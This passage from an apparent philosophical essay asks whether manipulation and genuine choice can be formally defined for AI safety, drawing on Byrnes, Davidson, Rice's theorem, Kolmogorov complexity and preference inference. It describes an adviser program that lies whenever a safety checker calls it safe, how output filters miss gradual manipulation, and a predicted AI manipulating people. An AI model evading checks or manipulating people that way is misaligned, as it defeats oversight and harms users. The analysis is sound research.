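Every formula for separating counsel from manipulation has so far misjudged some case. Researchers may just not have found the right one yet, but there are also general arguments that they never will. Such an argument might rule out every formal definition of agency, or only *faithful* ones, which agree with the everyday concept in every case. Or it might rule out definitions that are *useful* for some purpose, such as designing a safe machine or deciding a lawsuit. An unfaithful definition can still be useful, as the zoologists' concept of fish is.

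### A will without causes

Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the everyday concept rests on a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- *Premise 1.* In everyday thought, an act expresses a person's agency if it traces back to her will, and her will has no causes of its own.
- *Premise 2.* No such will exists, because everything a person wants has causes in her biology, her situation and her past.
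- *Premise 3.* None of the exact notions proposed as replacements separates counsel from manipulation in a way that a designer could build into a machine.
- *Conclusion.* Agency, manipulation and related notions have no true name, or at least none that would help to make AI systems safe.

Byrnes calls the conclusion his current guess. He supports the first premise with a theory of how the everyday picture arises. People often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when someone disgusted by a nappy thinks the disgustingness is in the nappy. He thinks that people surprised by what an animal or a person does similarly come to see unpredictability as part of its nature rather than a gap in their own knowledge. If they can predict the result but not the movements, they say that it wants the result. For example, they can predict that a man with a cup of coffee will drink, but not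 exactly how his hand will move. They apply the same picture to themselves and conclude that they contain a self that does the wanting and isn't caused to act by anything else.

On this picture, any explanation of what a person wants seems to weaken her agency, and a complete explanation seems to abolish it. A man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach made him want lunch may therefore feel slightly like a puppet. The picture also explains how people assign responsibility. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and regard her as his instrument. If he brainwashes her into wanting to rob a bank, they trace the robbery through her desire back to him.

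Experiments give the first premise mixed support. In 2006 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the world before a man's birth to deduce that he will rob a bank at a particular time. He does, and 76 per cent of participants said he acted of his own free will. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked whether anyone could be fully morally responsible in a world where earlier events make every decision inevitable, and 86 per cent said no. But when they described one man in that world murdering his family, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. People seem to require an uncaused will much more when they think in the abstract than when they judge a particular act. Byrnes himself thinks the picture is partly specific to Western culture.

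Byrnes also makes the stronger claim that the better one can model a person, the less sense it makes to say that she is expressing her agency or being manipulated. Someone programming a set of buttons and menus, or balancing a pile of rocks, works out how the system will respond and doesn't ask whether he is letting it fulfil itself. Byrnes expects increasingly capable AI to see people in much the same way. He compares this with the impression that the moon follows us as we walk at night. A NASA engineer can have that impression and still plot a course to the moon, because she relies on physics instead. A machine with a detailed model of people would likewise plan with that model, and its cruder notion of manipulation would no longer restrain it.

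This argument is convincing about an uncaused will, which explains less each time an observer finds another cause, but less convincing about the difference between the honest adviser and the liar. An observer who knew everything about the client and both advisers could work out that if an intervention made firm A sound, the honest adviser would say so and the client would take A. The liar would say "shaky" whatever the firm's condition, so the client would take B either way. Complete knowledge makes this difference easier to see. Byrnes's claim is stronger as a prediction about motives, since a machine might understand the difference perfectly and not care about it. But that wouldn't show that the difference can't be defined exactly, because a machine might also not care about entropy, which has an exact definition.

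### Replies to Byrnes

Wentworth thinks that non-manipulation probably does have a true name. He argues that a general problem-solver breaks a problem into smaller ones and gives them to different parts of itself. One part could often do better at its own task by taking over another part and using it for that task. If the parts did this freely, the whole could never carry out a complicated plan. Any general problem-solver must therefore stop its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this. He concedes that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives a reason to think that such a notion exists but doesn't identify it.

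Byrnes tested the idea on someone who wants to look nice that evening but whose wool sweater is wet. The dryer's hottest setting would dry the sweater in time but shrink it. The part of her mind working on drying could solve this problem by deleting the aim of looking nice, but that doesn't happen. Byrnes argued that this is because people don't have separate parts of this kind. Someone studying a large painting looks at one patch at a time but interprets it in light of the rest, and in the same way she keeps the aim of looking nice at the back of her mind while she thinks about the dryer. Wentworth replied that the drying part would be more likely to draw attention away from her other aims than to delete them, and that this does happen, since people often get absorbed in a task and forget its purpose. Byrnes agreed but added that they later notice the failure and learn from it. The only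 lesson he drew for AI was that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and learn from its mistakes about them.

Another reader suggested how a natural boundary might arise. A reasoner that discovers it will believe anything after reading a certain strange string of characters will want to fix that fault, but it won't try to stop evidence from changing its mind. After such repairs, others can influence it only by something like ordinary argument. This suggests that manipulation is influence by a route that the person would close if she knew about it. The criterion resembles Christman's test of whether a want is a person's own, and it has the same difficulty with a client who learns how the adviser changed her wants and doesn't mind.

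Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a single mind, the notion of interference may not extend to two people. Interference between the parts is bad when it makes the whole mind less likely to reach its goal. The client and her adviser have no such common standard, because they don't belong to a larger whole whose goal determines how much she should care about regular hours. People can also prevent interference without any single notion of it. A company, for example, uses budgets, passwords and a watchful manager to stop its departments from taking one another's staff and money.

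Another reply explains wanting through control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. In control theory, a system *controls for* a quantity if it acts to shrink the gap between that quantity and a target. If the client controls for being home by six, she takes a taxi instead of the bus when a meeting overruns by half an hour. One reader pointed out that this involves nothing magical, and that an observer can still ask what gave her that target. The reader thought most everyday talk of wanting and agency could be rescued this way with a little work.

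Byrnes accepted that exact notions of this kind exist. He wrote that an everyday concept can be a bundle of associations that don't fit together, while a similar concept is mathematically well defined and captures many of those associations. He considered it pointless to argue about whether the everyday concept was "really" an imperfect version of the exact one. He mentioned that Dennett, who defended a kind of free will compatible with determinism in a 1984 book, wrote in a new 2015 preface that perhaps he should have recommended abandoning the term "free will".

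This concession means the first two premises can't establish the conclusion by themselves. Everyday ideas about motion are also wrong in places, as Byrnes points out, yet many correspond roughly to exact ideas in physics. His argument therefore depends on the third premise, and control theory doesn't refute that premise. After the adviser's months of work, the client controls for regular hours as steadily as she once controlled for interesting projects. Byrnes makes a similar point about Vingean agency. A man brainwashed into wanting paperclips may pursue them by plans that nobody can foresee, so he is still a Vingean agent.

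Another of Byrnes's readers described deceptive manipulation without mentioning free will. One party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Ward and his co-authors' definition of deception, which uses causal models, shows that much of this can be made exact. Byrnes answered that a particular example needn't mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms still affects how people understand manipulation. He added that he had discussed free will mainly to make people doubt that a true name must exist. People can be almost sure that "sock" can be defined even if they don't have a definition, but he thinks nobody is entitled to the same confidence about manipulation.

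Some readers were content to do without a definition. One agreed that the problem is real and has no perfect solution, but thought people's rough judgement would draw the line well enough to give them a future they liked. This reader accepted most of Byrnes's conclusion but denied that it matters much. Byrnes replied that influence can gradually shift the judgement itself. That is a reason to want an exact definition, but it doesn't show whether one is possible.

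Byrnes's argument doesn't rule out formal definitions in general. If the first premise is true, a faithful definition would be easy to write: an act is a person's own if it comes from her uncaused will. By the second premise, no act meets this definition, so it would be exact and faithful but useless. Whether an unfaithful definition could be useful depends on the third premise, which rests on a survey of existing ideas and on Byrnes's own purpose. He works on AI systems with motives loosely modelled on the brain's, and his methods for giving such a system a goal work only for fairly simple goals. A definition too abstract for those methods might still be useful to a court, or to an engineer working on a different kind of system.

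### Davidson on laws of the mind

Byrnes's argument depends on a mistake in how people think about the will. An older argument doesn't assume any mistake. In *Mental Events* (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. A mental description uses a verb such as "believes", "wants" or "intends". A *strict law* lists every condition that could affect the result, so it has no exceptions, apart from any pure chance in nature. If Davidson is right, no such law leads from the state of a woman's brain, or from the movements of her body, to what she intends. One can set out his reasoning like this:

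- *Premise 1.* An observer can attribute a belief or a want to someone only as part of a larger pattern of attitudes that makes her, on the whole, consistent and reasonable.
- *Premise 2.* The observer must therefore be ready to revise any attribution when new evidence makes a different pattern more reasonable.
- *Premise 3.* Physical descriptions don't have to meet this standard.
- *Premise 4.* A strict law would settle what she believes from the physical facts alone, even where the standard of reasonableness favoured a different attribution.
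- *Conclusion.* There are no strict laws connecting the mental and the physical.

Davidson illustrated the first premise by trying to define, in terms of behaviour, the belief that there is life on Mars. One possible definition is that a man believes this if he answers "yes" when asked whether there is. But this works only if he understands English, took the sounds as a question and meant to answer. Each added condition brings in another mental term, and Davidson saw no end to the process.

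Davidson compared the standard of reasonableness with the rules for measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Someone who seemed to find an exception would suspect that her ruler was wrong or that the rods had bent, because without the rule it would make no sense to give the rods lengths. He thought that attributing beliefs depends on a fair amount of consistency in the same way. An observer who could find no sensible pattern in what someone said and did would have no grounds for crediting that person with one belief instead of another.

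Davidson admitted that nothing he could say for his conclusion "deserves to be called a proof". He accepted that some physical description might fit all and only the events of one kind, such as decisions, though it might be a long and uninformative list of alternatives. He claimed that nobody would have reason to rely on it for the next case. He thought that anyone who insisted on a law based on such a description would be changing the subject, but he conceded that there is no clear line between changing the subject and saying something new about the old one. Carnap deliberately changed the subject a little in his explications, so this charge would not have worried him much.

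Later philosophers have tried to strengthen the step from the standard of reasonableness to the absence of laws. Jaegwon Kim considered someone who believes that firm A is shaky and that a shaky firm is a bad risk. She ought to believe that A is a bad risk, and an observer wouldn't credit her with the first two beliefs if she lacked the third. Kim took this connection to hold necessarily. If strict laws tied the first two beliefs to one brain state and the third to another, a physical law leading from the one state to the other would explain why the third belief follows. But physical laws could have been different, so the connection between the beliefs would not be necessary.

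The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* objects that Kim's argument needs a strict law about how people's beliefs follow from one another, and Davidson denied that any such laws exist. According to the entry, each of the other versions relies on a feature of the mental that physical things also have or that doesn't conflict with strict laws. One version, for example, relies on the huge number of circumstances that affect what a person will do, but a huge number also affect whether a struck match lights. Jackman, in *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, argues that Davidson's own version is plausible only if one blurs two different ways of understanding the ideal of rationality.

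#### Sciences without strict laws

Even if Davidson's conclusion is true, most sciences manage without strict laws. Geologists say that older layers of rock lie below younger ones, other things being equal, but slow folding of the Earth's crust can turn the layers over. According to Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, the laws of psychology and economics also hold only when other things are equal. Fodor (1974) challenged the assumption that psychology has to reduce to physics because its subject matter is physical. He pointed out that, on this assumption, the more sciences like psychology succeed, the more they ought to disappear. Davidson would not have objected, because he thought that most practical knowledge, and most science, consists of rough generalisations that one could make exact only in a different vocabulary.

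Philosophers still disagree about what rough laws mean. "Other things being equal, people take the job they think best" would be empty if it meant only "people take the job they think best, except when they don't". Stephen Schiffer doubted that anyone could say exactly what would make such laws in psychology true, and Fodor replied that it is possible. Fischer reviewed the debate more than ten years later and concluded that both positions still had merit. But people can use a rough law without settling the debate, as economists do when they predict that a higher price will reduce sales.

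Davidson's argument doesn't apply to most of the causal-model definitions of intent and deception, for a simpler reason. These definitions take an agent's beliefs and utilities as given and define intent and deception in terms of them, so they don't connect the mental with the physical. Davidson could have no general objection to calculating with beliefs and utilities, since he had helped to run experiments on measuring them in the 1950s. His argument casts doubt on the step before the calculation, which is finding out what a real person believes and wants.

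By the behavioural test of belief that Ward and his colleagues use, the client has a belief about firm A only if what she observed about it could change what she does. Suppose she would take B whatever she observed about A, because she wants to live near her mother. Then by this test she doesn't believe that A is sound, even if she is certain of it. The natural repair is to test her in a situation where the condition of firm A matters to her. But the experimenter then has to know what matters to her, which is another mental fact, as Davidson would have predicted. This isn't a problem in a simulated game, because the designer has written the players' utilities into the program.

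At most, the argument rules out an exact rule that takes only physical facts as input and fits everyday talk of belief and intention. It still allows exact definitions that take beliefs and wants as input, and rough but useful ways of finding out what those are. But it weakens the comparison with entropy. Davidson held that there are no strict laws even within psychology, since a blow to the head can interrupt any train of thought. Laws about intent or usurpation would therefore have exceptions, whereas the second law of thermodynamics has no known exceptions outside very small systems, in which entropy can briefly fall.

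### Usurpation as a moral word

Suppose a philosopher could read off everything that the client and her adviser believe and want. She might still be unable to say whether he usurped her choice, because to usurp is to take something without having the right to it. "Genuine" also expresses approval. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage *thick*, because they both describe an act and evaluate it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, since someone who hears only that an act was wrong learns almost nothing about what happened. If usurpation and genuine choice are thick concepts, there is an argument against defining them in neutral terms:

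- *Premise 1.* To say that someone usurped a choice, or that a choice was genuine, is partly to make a moral judgement.
- *Premise 2.* The acts to which such a word applies have nothing in common that one could describe without making moral judgements.
- *Conclusion.* No value-free definition applies to exactly those acts.

The first premise is plausible. Suppose a woman chooses a nursing home for her father, who can no longer understand the options, and a neighbour with forged papers chooses the same home for another man in the same condition. Both settle the choice, but people would accuse only the neighbour of usurping it. A definition could include a variable for legal authority, but the law can be unjust. Until 1965 a husband in France could legally object to his wife taking a job, and many people would now say a husband who did so usurped her choice. Knobe found that people's moral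 views seem to influence whether they call a side effect intentional, which suggests that even "intentionally" may not be morally neutral.

The second premise is more controversial. John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone who didn't share a community's moral outlook, or at least understand it from the inside, might be unable to predict how its members would apply a thick word to new cases. An example Philippa Foot gave in 1958 seems to contradict this. She suggested that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. An anthropologist with no views about manners could learn to recognise such behaviour. In 2000 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith added that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. They could hardly do this if the examples had nothing in common apart from the word.

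This reply shows that there is probably some pattern, but it could be too complicated for anyone to write down. Davidson thought that two acts can't differ morally if they are alike in every descriptive respect, but that there was good reason to believe nobody can define moral properties in descriptive terms. So the neutral facts could settle every case of usurpation even if no neutral formula covers them all.

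#### Concepts that people go on disputing

W. B. Gallie gave a different reason for pessimism in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He imagined a sport in which teams become champions by playing best, not by scoring most. One team relies on speed and another on accuracy, and the supporters of each have good reasons to think its style is best. They never settle the question, even though they are arguing about the same thing. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice are like this. Such a concept names something that people value. It has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently, and new circumstances can change how people apply it. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word.

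Genuine choice fits this description well. Sen emphasises having options worth choosing, Frankfurt emphasises wanting to be moved by the motive one acts on, and Christman emphasises how the desire arose. Steven Lukes made a similar claim about power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the supreme exercise of power is to give people the desires one wants them to have, as the adviser in case 5 does. To show that this harms them, an observer needs a view of what is really in their interests, and that view depends on the observer's values.

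Gallie also required that the people in the dispute look back to a common model, as rival schools of painting may all claim to continue the same tradition. Otherwise they may be using one word for two things, as when "manipulation" covers both trickery and pressure. It isn't obvious that people who disagree about genuine choice share such a model. A long dispute may also end. Even if it never did, each side could still define its own version exactly, though no single definition would win everybody's agreement.

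#### Values as an input

Someone who accepts that usurpation is a moral concept can still define it formally by making the moral judgements an explicit input. The definition then takes a causal model together with a list *E* of the means that one party may not use on another. For example, an adviser usurps a choice if

1. he uses a means that *E* forbids, and
2. the client would have chosen differently if he had kept to *E*.

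Suppose one person thinks that an adviser has only an advocate's duties, so he may not lie or withdraw offers. Another person thinks that he has a trustee's duties. He must then also tell the client every fact he knows that would change her choice, and he may not secretly set out to change what she wants. The same definition gives these results:

| Did the adviser usurp her choice? | With an advocate's duties | With a trustee's duties |
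|---|---|---|
| Case 1: honest advice | No | No |
| Case 2: a lie | Yes | Yes |
| Case 3: selected truths | No | Yes |
| Case 4: lapsed offers | Yes | Yes |
| Case 5: changed wants | No | Yes |

The two lists agree about honest advice, the lie and the lapsed offers, but differ about the cases that people find hard. Two friends who disagree about the selected truths can now see that they disagree about what an adviser owes his client, not about what happened.

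Lawyers already use definitions of this kind. In English law, theft means dishonestly taking another person's property with the intention of depriving her of it permanently. The statute leaves "dishonestly" largely undefined, and in each trial the jury or magistrates supply the standards of ordinary decent people. One of Byrnes's readers proposed a definition of manipulation that also depends on a moral standard: counsel helps a person to reason more clearly about what is good, while manipulation leads her away from the good by deceiving her or bypassing her reason. By this definition, a parent who persuades a child to prefer education to drugs is not manipulating him. But the reader treated the good as something that reason can discover. People who disagree about what is good would need to state their standards before applying the definition, and they might classify the same sermon differently.

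The definition gets much, but not all, of its content from the list *E*. If the list simply forbade "usurping", the definition would be circular. The second condition also matters, because a liar whose client would have taken B anyway has wronged her without taking over her choice. The list also has to use terms that can be applied without further judgement, which is harder than it looks. A trustee who must report every fact that would change the client's choice would have to tell a superstitious client that firm A's office is number 13. Limiting his duty to relevant facts would fix this, but then someone has to decide which facts are relevant.

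The moral argument therefore rules out a faithful definition only if the definition is value-free and the second premise is true. It doesn't rule out a definition that takes values as an input, which can be useful even to people who supply different values. Such a definition may not satisfy someone who hoped mathematics would also settle the moral question.

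## What cannot be computed or proved about an agent

Even if everyone accepted a formal definition of usurpation, including the list of means that an adviser may not use, two limits would remain that a faster computer couldn't remove. Some questions about programs are *undecidable*, meaning no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. And a person's behaviour leaves her wants *underdetermined*, because even a complete record of what she does fits more than one account of what she wants.

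### Checking whether a program usurps choices

An engineer might want a checker that reads the code of any advice program and returns "safe" if the program never usurps a client's choice, or "unsafe" if it sometimes does. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make any such checker fail. A programmer writes an adviser that runs a copy of the checker on the adviser's own code. If the checker returns "safe", the adviser lies to its next client about firm A. If it returns "unsafe", the adviser is honest with everyone. The checker is wrong either way. Since programs can obtain their own code, such an adviser could be built for any checker, so no checker can always be right. Turing's 1936 proof about the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program eventually stops, uses the same idea.

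The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). *Rice's theorem* concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as being more than a thousand lines long, which anyone can check by counting. But whether a program ever usurps a choice depends only on what the program does, at least once the definition comes with a fixed description of the client.

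The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out, turns any such checker into a solution to the halting problem. For usurpation it goes like this:

1. Take any program M and any input *w*.
2. Write an adviser that first runs M on *w* in silence. If M ever stops, the adviser lies to its client.
3. If M stops, this adviser usurps a choice. If M runs for ever, the adviser never says anything, so it never usurps one.
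4. A checker for usurpation would therefore reveal whether M stops on *w*, whatever M and *w* are. Turing showed that no procedure can do this, so the checker can't exist.

For example, M might search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and a power *n* above 2 for which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that there are none. For about 350 years, nobody could have known whether an adviser that waits for this search to succeed would ever lie. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that the search can never succeed, so the adviser would never lie.

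Rice's theorem also applies to the behavioural test for intent, because what a program would do if an outcome were guaranteed is a fact about its behaviour. The theorem doesn't directly cover definitions based on how training would have changed a program under other conditions, since two programs with different histories can behave identically. But one can often prove that these definitions are undecidable too, using the same trick of running an unknown program first.

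The theorem also limits what can be proved. Suppose every safe program had a proof of its safety from some fixed set of true axioms. A computer could search through all possible proofs while also trying the program on more and more clients. It would eventually find either a proof that the program is safe or a client whose choice the program usurped. The computer would then be a checker that works for every program, which is impossible. So for any such set of axioms, some program never usurps a choice, but its safety cannot be proved from those axioms. Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic has the same kind of unprovable truths. Adding axioms makes some of them provable but leaves others unprovable.

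### What engineers can still verify

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program. It still allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know". An engineer who rejects every program that gets this answer will turn away some harmless programs but will never approve a harmful one.

The engineer can also write the program so that a proof exists. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from a few components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They argue that engineers should design systems to be safe, and not expect to establish the safety of an arbitrary system afterwards. An adviser that can only display entries from a list of checked facts, and has no access to the client's offers, can't lie to the client or let an offer lapse, however cleverly it chooses what to display. It can still steer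 the client by choosing which facts to display, so the engineer would need a separate proof that it doesn't.

Another design adds a filter that tests each of the program's outputs and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. This works for any program that always finishes, provided someone can write the test, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main difficulty. A filter that tests one remark at a time would also miss the gradual campaign in case 5.

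If a program always finishes and its inputs have a fixed length, its safety is decidable, because an engineer could in principle try every input. But an input of *L* bits can take 2ᴸ values. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, which is far too many to test. For some neural networks, an engineer can work faster by checking whole regions of inputs that the network treats in the same way.

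A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, and its makers cap the number of words, so every answer ends. If a programmer puts the model inside a loop that continues until it produces a certain result, the system may never stop, and this can make its safety undecidable. Limiting the number of rounds makes safety decidable again, but it doesn't make the system safe, and it prevents the system from doing anything that needs more rounds.

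Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle any real program can be checked. Checking every possible state is impractical, however, because a machine with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 of them, a number with more than 300,000 digits. A particular modern AI system has finite memory and finishes computing each answer, so undecidability is a poor explanation of why it is hard to verify. The obstacles are its size and the lack of an agreed statement of what to verify.

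### Exactly defined but uncomputable

A quantity can be well defined even if no procedure computes it. One example is the *Kolmogorov complexity* used in algorithmic thermodynamics, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is usually no shorter way to produce the record than to store all of it. The complexity depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them.

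The proof that no program can calculate this quantity for every string is short. Suppose one could, and build it into a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is above a million bits. Such a string exists, because there are more strings of any given length than there are shorter programs. Suppose also that the second program, including the calculator, is 100,000 bits long. It then prints a string that, by definition, no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the calculator can't exist. (If the program were longer than a million bits, one could use a larger number than a million, which would hardly lengthen it.)

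Kolmogorov complexity can be approximated only from above. If a compression program shrinks a file to 5,000 bits, the file's complexity is at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the program that unpacks it. A better method may later lower that figure, but no general method can determine when it has reached the minimum. A definition of agency that used Kolmogorov complexity could therefore be exact, but anyone applying it would have to rely on estimates.

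### Predicting one's own decisions

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Seth Lloyd applies these ideas to people. He calls anything that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision a *decider*, and he assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the process. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can determine whether a decider will ever reach a decision.

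Most real decisions have a deadline, so Lloyd also considers deciders that count as answering "no" if they haven't answered after T steps of calculation. A computer can predict their answers by running them for T steps, but Lloyd proves that any method that works for all of them must sometimes take more than T steps. Suppose some method never did. One could then build a contrary decider that takes the description of any decider, uses the method to predict what that decider would answer when given its own description, and answers the opposite. The contrary decider would also finish in time, so when given its own description, it would have to answer the opposite of what it answers, which is impossible.

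Lloyd concludes that a decider can't in general know what it will decide without going through a process at least as long as deciding. He thinks this explains why people feel free even if the world is deterministic. The proof shows only that any method fails for some deciders on some questions, so a particular decision can still be easy to predict. For example, Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, and he could have known too by looking at his old receipts.

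The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an adviser predicting how the client will react to a particular remark, because he only needs to be right about her often enough, not about every possible decider. The theorem also concerns the number of steps in a calculation, not the time they take, so a computer simulating her brain might need more steps than she does and still finish first. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist might read a decision from someone's neural signals before that person knows it.

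Lloyd's *Turing test for free will* consists of four questions that a decider asks itself. Am I a decider? Do I use reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I model, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions? A decider that can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it allocates memory to its own operations and cannot predict its decisions without running the procedures that make them. The test concerns whether a decider is likely to believe it is free, not whether its motives are its own. If an adviser spent months changing what a client wants, the client would still give the same four answers.

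### Unpredictability as a definition of agency

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, goes further than Lloyd and treats unpredictability as part of being a truly autonomous agent. The argument uses *computational irreducibility*, an idea that the physicist Stephen Wolfram made well known. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its result much faster than running it. The movements of the planets are not irreducible, because an astronomer can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead without working through every day in between.

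Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its present input, generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and can read from and act on its environment. The paper argues that any autonomous system that can achieve arbitrary goals must be *Turing-complete*, meaning able to run any program. It follows that some question about its future behaviour is undecidable.

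The three conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. A thermostat meets all three if it switches its heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leaves it as it was in between. Its behaviour at 20 degrees depends on its internal state, and it reads and changes the temperature of the room. Yet if the room warms or cools by a degree an hour, the thermostat's behaviour is easy to predict a year ahead. Azadi's proof describes how to set up a system with internal states so that it imitates a universal computer, which shows only that some autonomous systems can do so. The additional assumption about arbitrary goals is not true of people, and it assumes most of the conclusion, since a system that could achieve the goal of finishing any given computation would already be Turing-complete.

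The formula for irreducibility contains a separate mistake. It requires the Kolmogorov complexity of a process's output, given its input, to be about as large as the number of steps the process takes. No fixed deterministic process that runs for long can meet this requirement, because its rule is a short program for producing the output. Azadi's example of an irreducible process is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row turns black or white depending on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The full history of a million steps takes up an enormous amount of space, but anyone who has the starting row can reproduce it from the rule (8 bits), the number 1,000,000 (20 bits) and a short program that applies the rule. The history takes longer to work out as the number of steps grows, but its shortest description, given the starting row, stays short.

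Kapelko tries to reconcile two existing definitions of agency, one of which he takes from Azadi's paper. By that definition, nobody can compress the behaviour of an agent with true freedom of choice into a simple algorithm, and the complexity of the agent's life history grows in proportion to time. By the other definition, an agent is something that optimises, so an ideal agent is predictable and therefore unfree by the first definition. Kapelko answers that an observer who knew what the agent optimises would still need its entire past experience to predict it. He admits that his resulting definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

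A random number generator shows that incompressibility isn't enough for agency. If a device produces bits from radioactive decay, its output will almost always be nearly incompressible, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Yet the device has no goal, and it wouldn't behave differently if its output had different effects. If an engineer used it to switch the thermostat's heater at random whenever the room was between 19 and 21 degrees, the thermostat would be less predictable but no more of an agent. Lloyd similarly observes that people usually toss a coin when they can't make a decision themselves.

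Azadi and Kapelko could answer that they don't consider unpredictability sufficient. Azadi's fuller notion of agency includes reliably achieving a goal, and Kapelko's includes empowerment, the ability to control what happens. These additions exclude the bare generator, but then the goal and the control, not unpredictability, distinguish it from an agent. Unpredictability isn't necessary either, since a choice that follows from a person's own values may be easy to predict.

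A sequence can be unpredictable in practice and still be compressible, although these definitions treat unpredictability and incompressibility as one property. The generators in encryption software produce such sequences. From a secret 256-bit number, a generator can produce a billion bits that nobody without the secret can practically predict. The output is easy to compress in principle, because the program and the secret are enough to reproduce all of it. It therefore lacks the complexity that Kapelko requires of a free agent, although no outside observer could distinguish it from the output of the radioactive device.

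The mathematics doesn't support Azadi's further claim that AI systems, however complex, can't have genuine agency. An ordinary program can meet the three conditions for autonomy and be Turing-complete, and the proof works by comparing agents with computers.

### What behaviour leaves open

To apply a definition of intent to a real person, we first have to find out what she wants, and the obvious evidence is what she does. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of computer science, researchers try to infer goals from behaviour, usually by assuming that people act rationally apart from some random errors.

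Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without such an assumption. They give her every advantage, including perfect knowledge of the person's policy π, so that she already knows what he or she would do in every situation. They then divide the person into a reward function R, which represents goals, and a *planner* *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair fits the evidence if

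*p*(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

The client's choice among the three jobs shows what this means. The table gives three explanations of it.

| Explanation | Utilities of A, B and C | How she chooses | From all three | If A is gone |
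|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10, 6, 3 | Takes the job she wants most | A | B |
| Perverse | −10, −6, −3 | Takes the job she wants least | A | B |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | Goes down a fixed list: A, B, C | A | B |

Watching her make more choices doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same choice in every situation she could face. But they imply different ways to help her. A helper who accepted the perverse explanation would try to get her job C. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if a helper knows nothing about someone's real goals, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible goals is at least half the largest possible loss.

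#### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists generally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle known as *Occam's razor*, and Kolmogorov complexity makes "simplest" exact. By this measure, the perverse explanation is at most slightly more complicated than the rational one, although most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. It adds only two minus signs, one in front of the utilities and one in the planner, which take a few symbols at most in any reasonable programming language.

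The indifferent explanation is about as simple as an explanation of the client's whole policy can be, because any such explanation has to contain about as much information as the policy itself, and this one contains hardly anything else. The same is true of the explanation that she values whatever she does at 1 and everything else at 0, and so always does exactly what she wants. Assigning values in this way also made a falling boulder a perfect maximiser.

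A sensible explanation has to contain more. One might be that the client wants to be home by six but often misjudges how long meetings take. This explanation has to separate her mistakes from her aims, and her policy doesn't show which actions are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strongly this bias affects each person, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and one person may change her mind about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they present this as a conjecture that they can't prove without a formal definition of "sensible".

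Only someone who already knew the sensible explanation could design a programming language that makes it the simplest by writing it as a single symbol. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because the indifferent explanation also runs quickly.

#### Changed wants or overridden wants

The same ambiguity affects case 5. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who acts on her own goals in some situations, and in others does what somebody has manipulated or forced her into doing. Applied to the client after the adviser's months of work, their analysis gives three explanations that fit everything she does:

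- She is as rational as before and now has different wants.
- The adviser has overridden her ability to pursue her wants, but by coincidence he has her do just what her new wants require.
- She still wants what she wanted before, and the adviser has got her to act against it.

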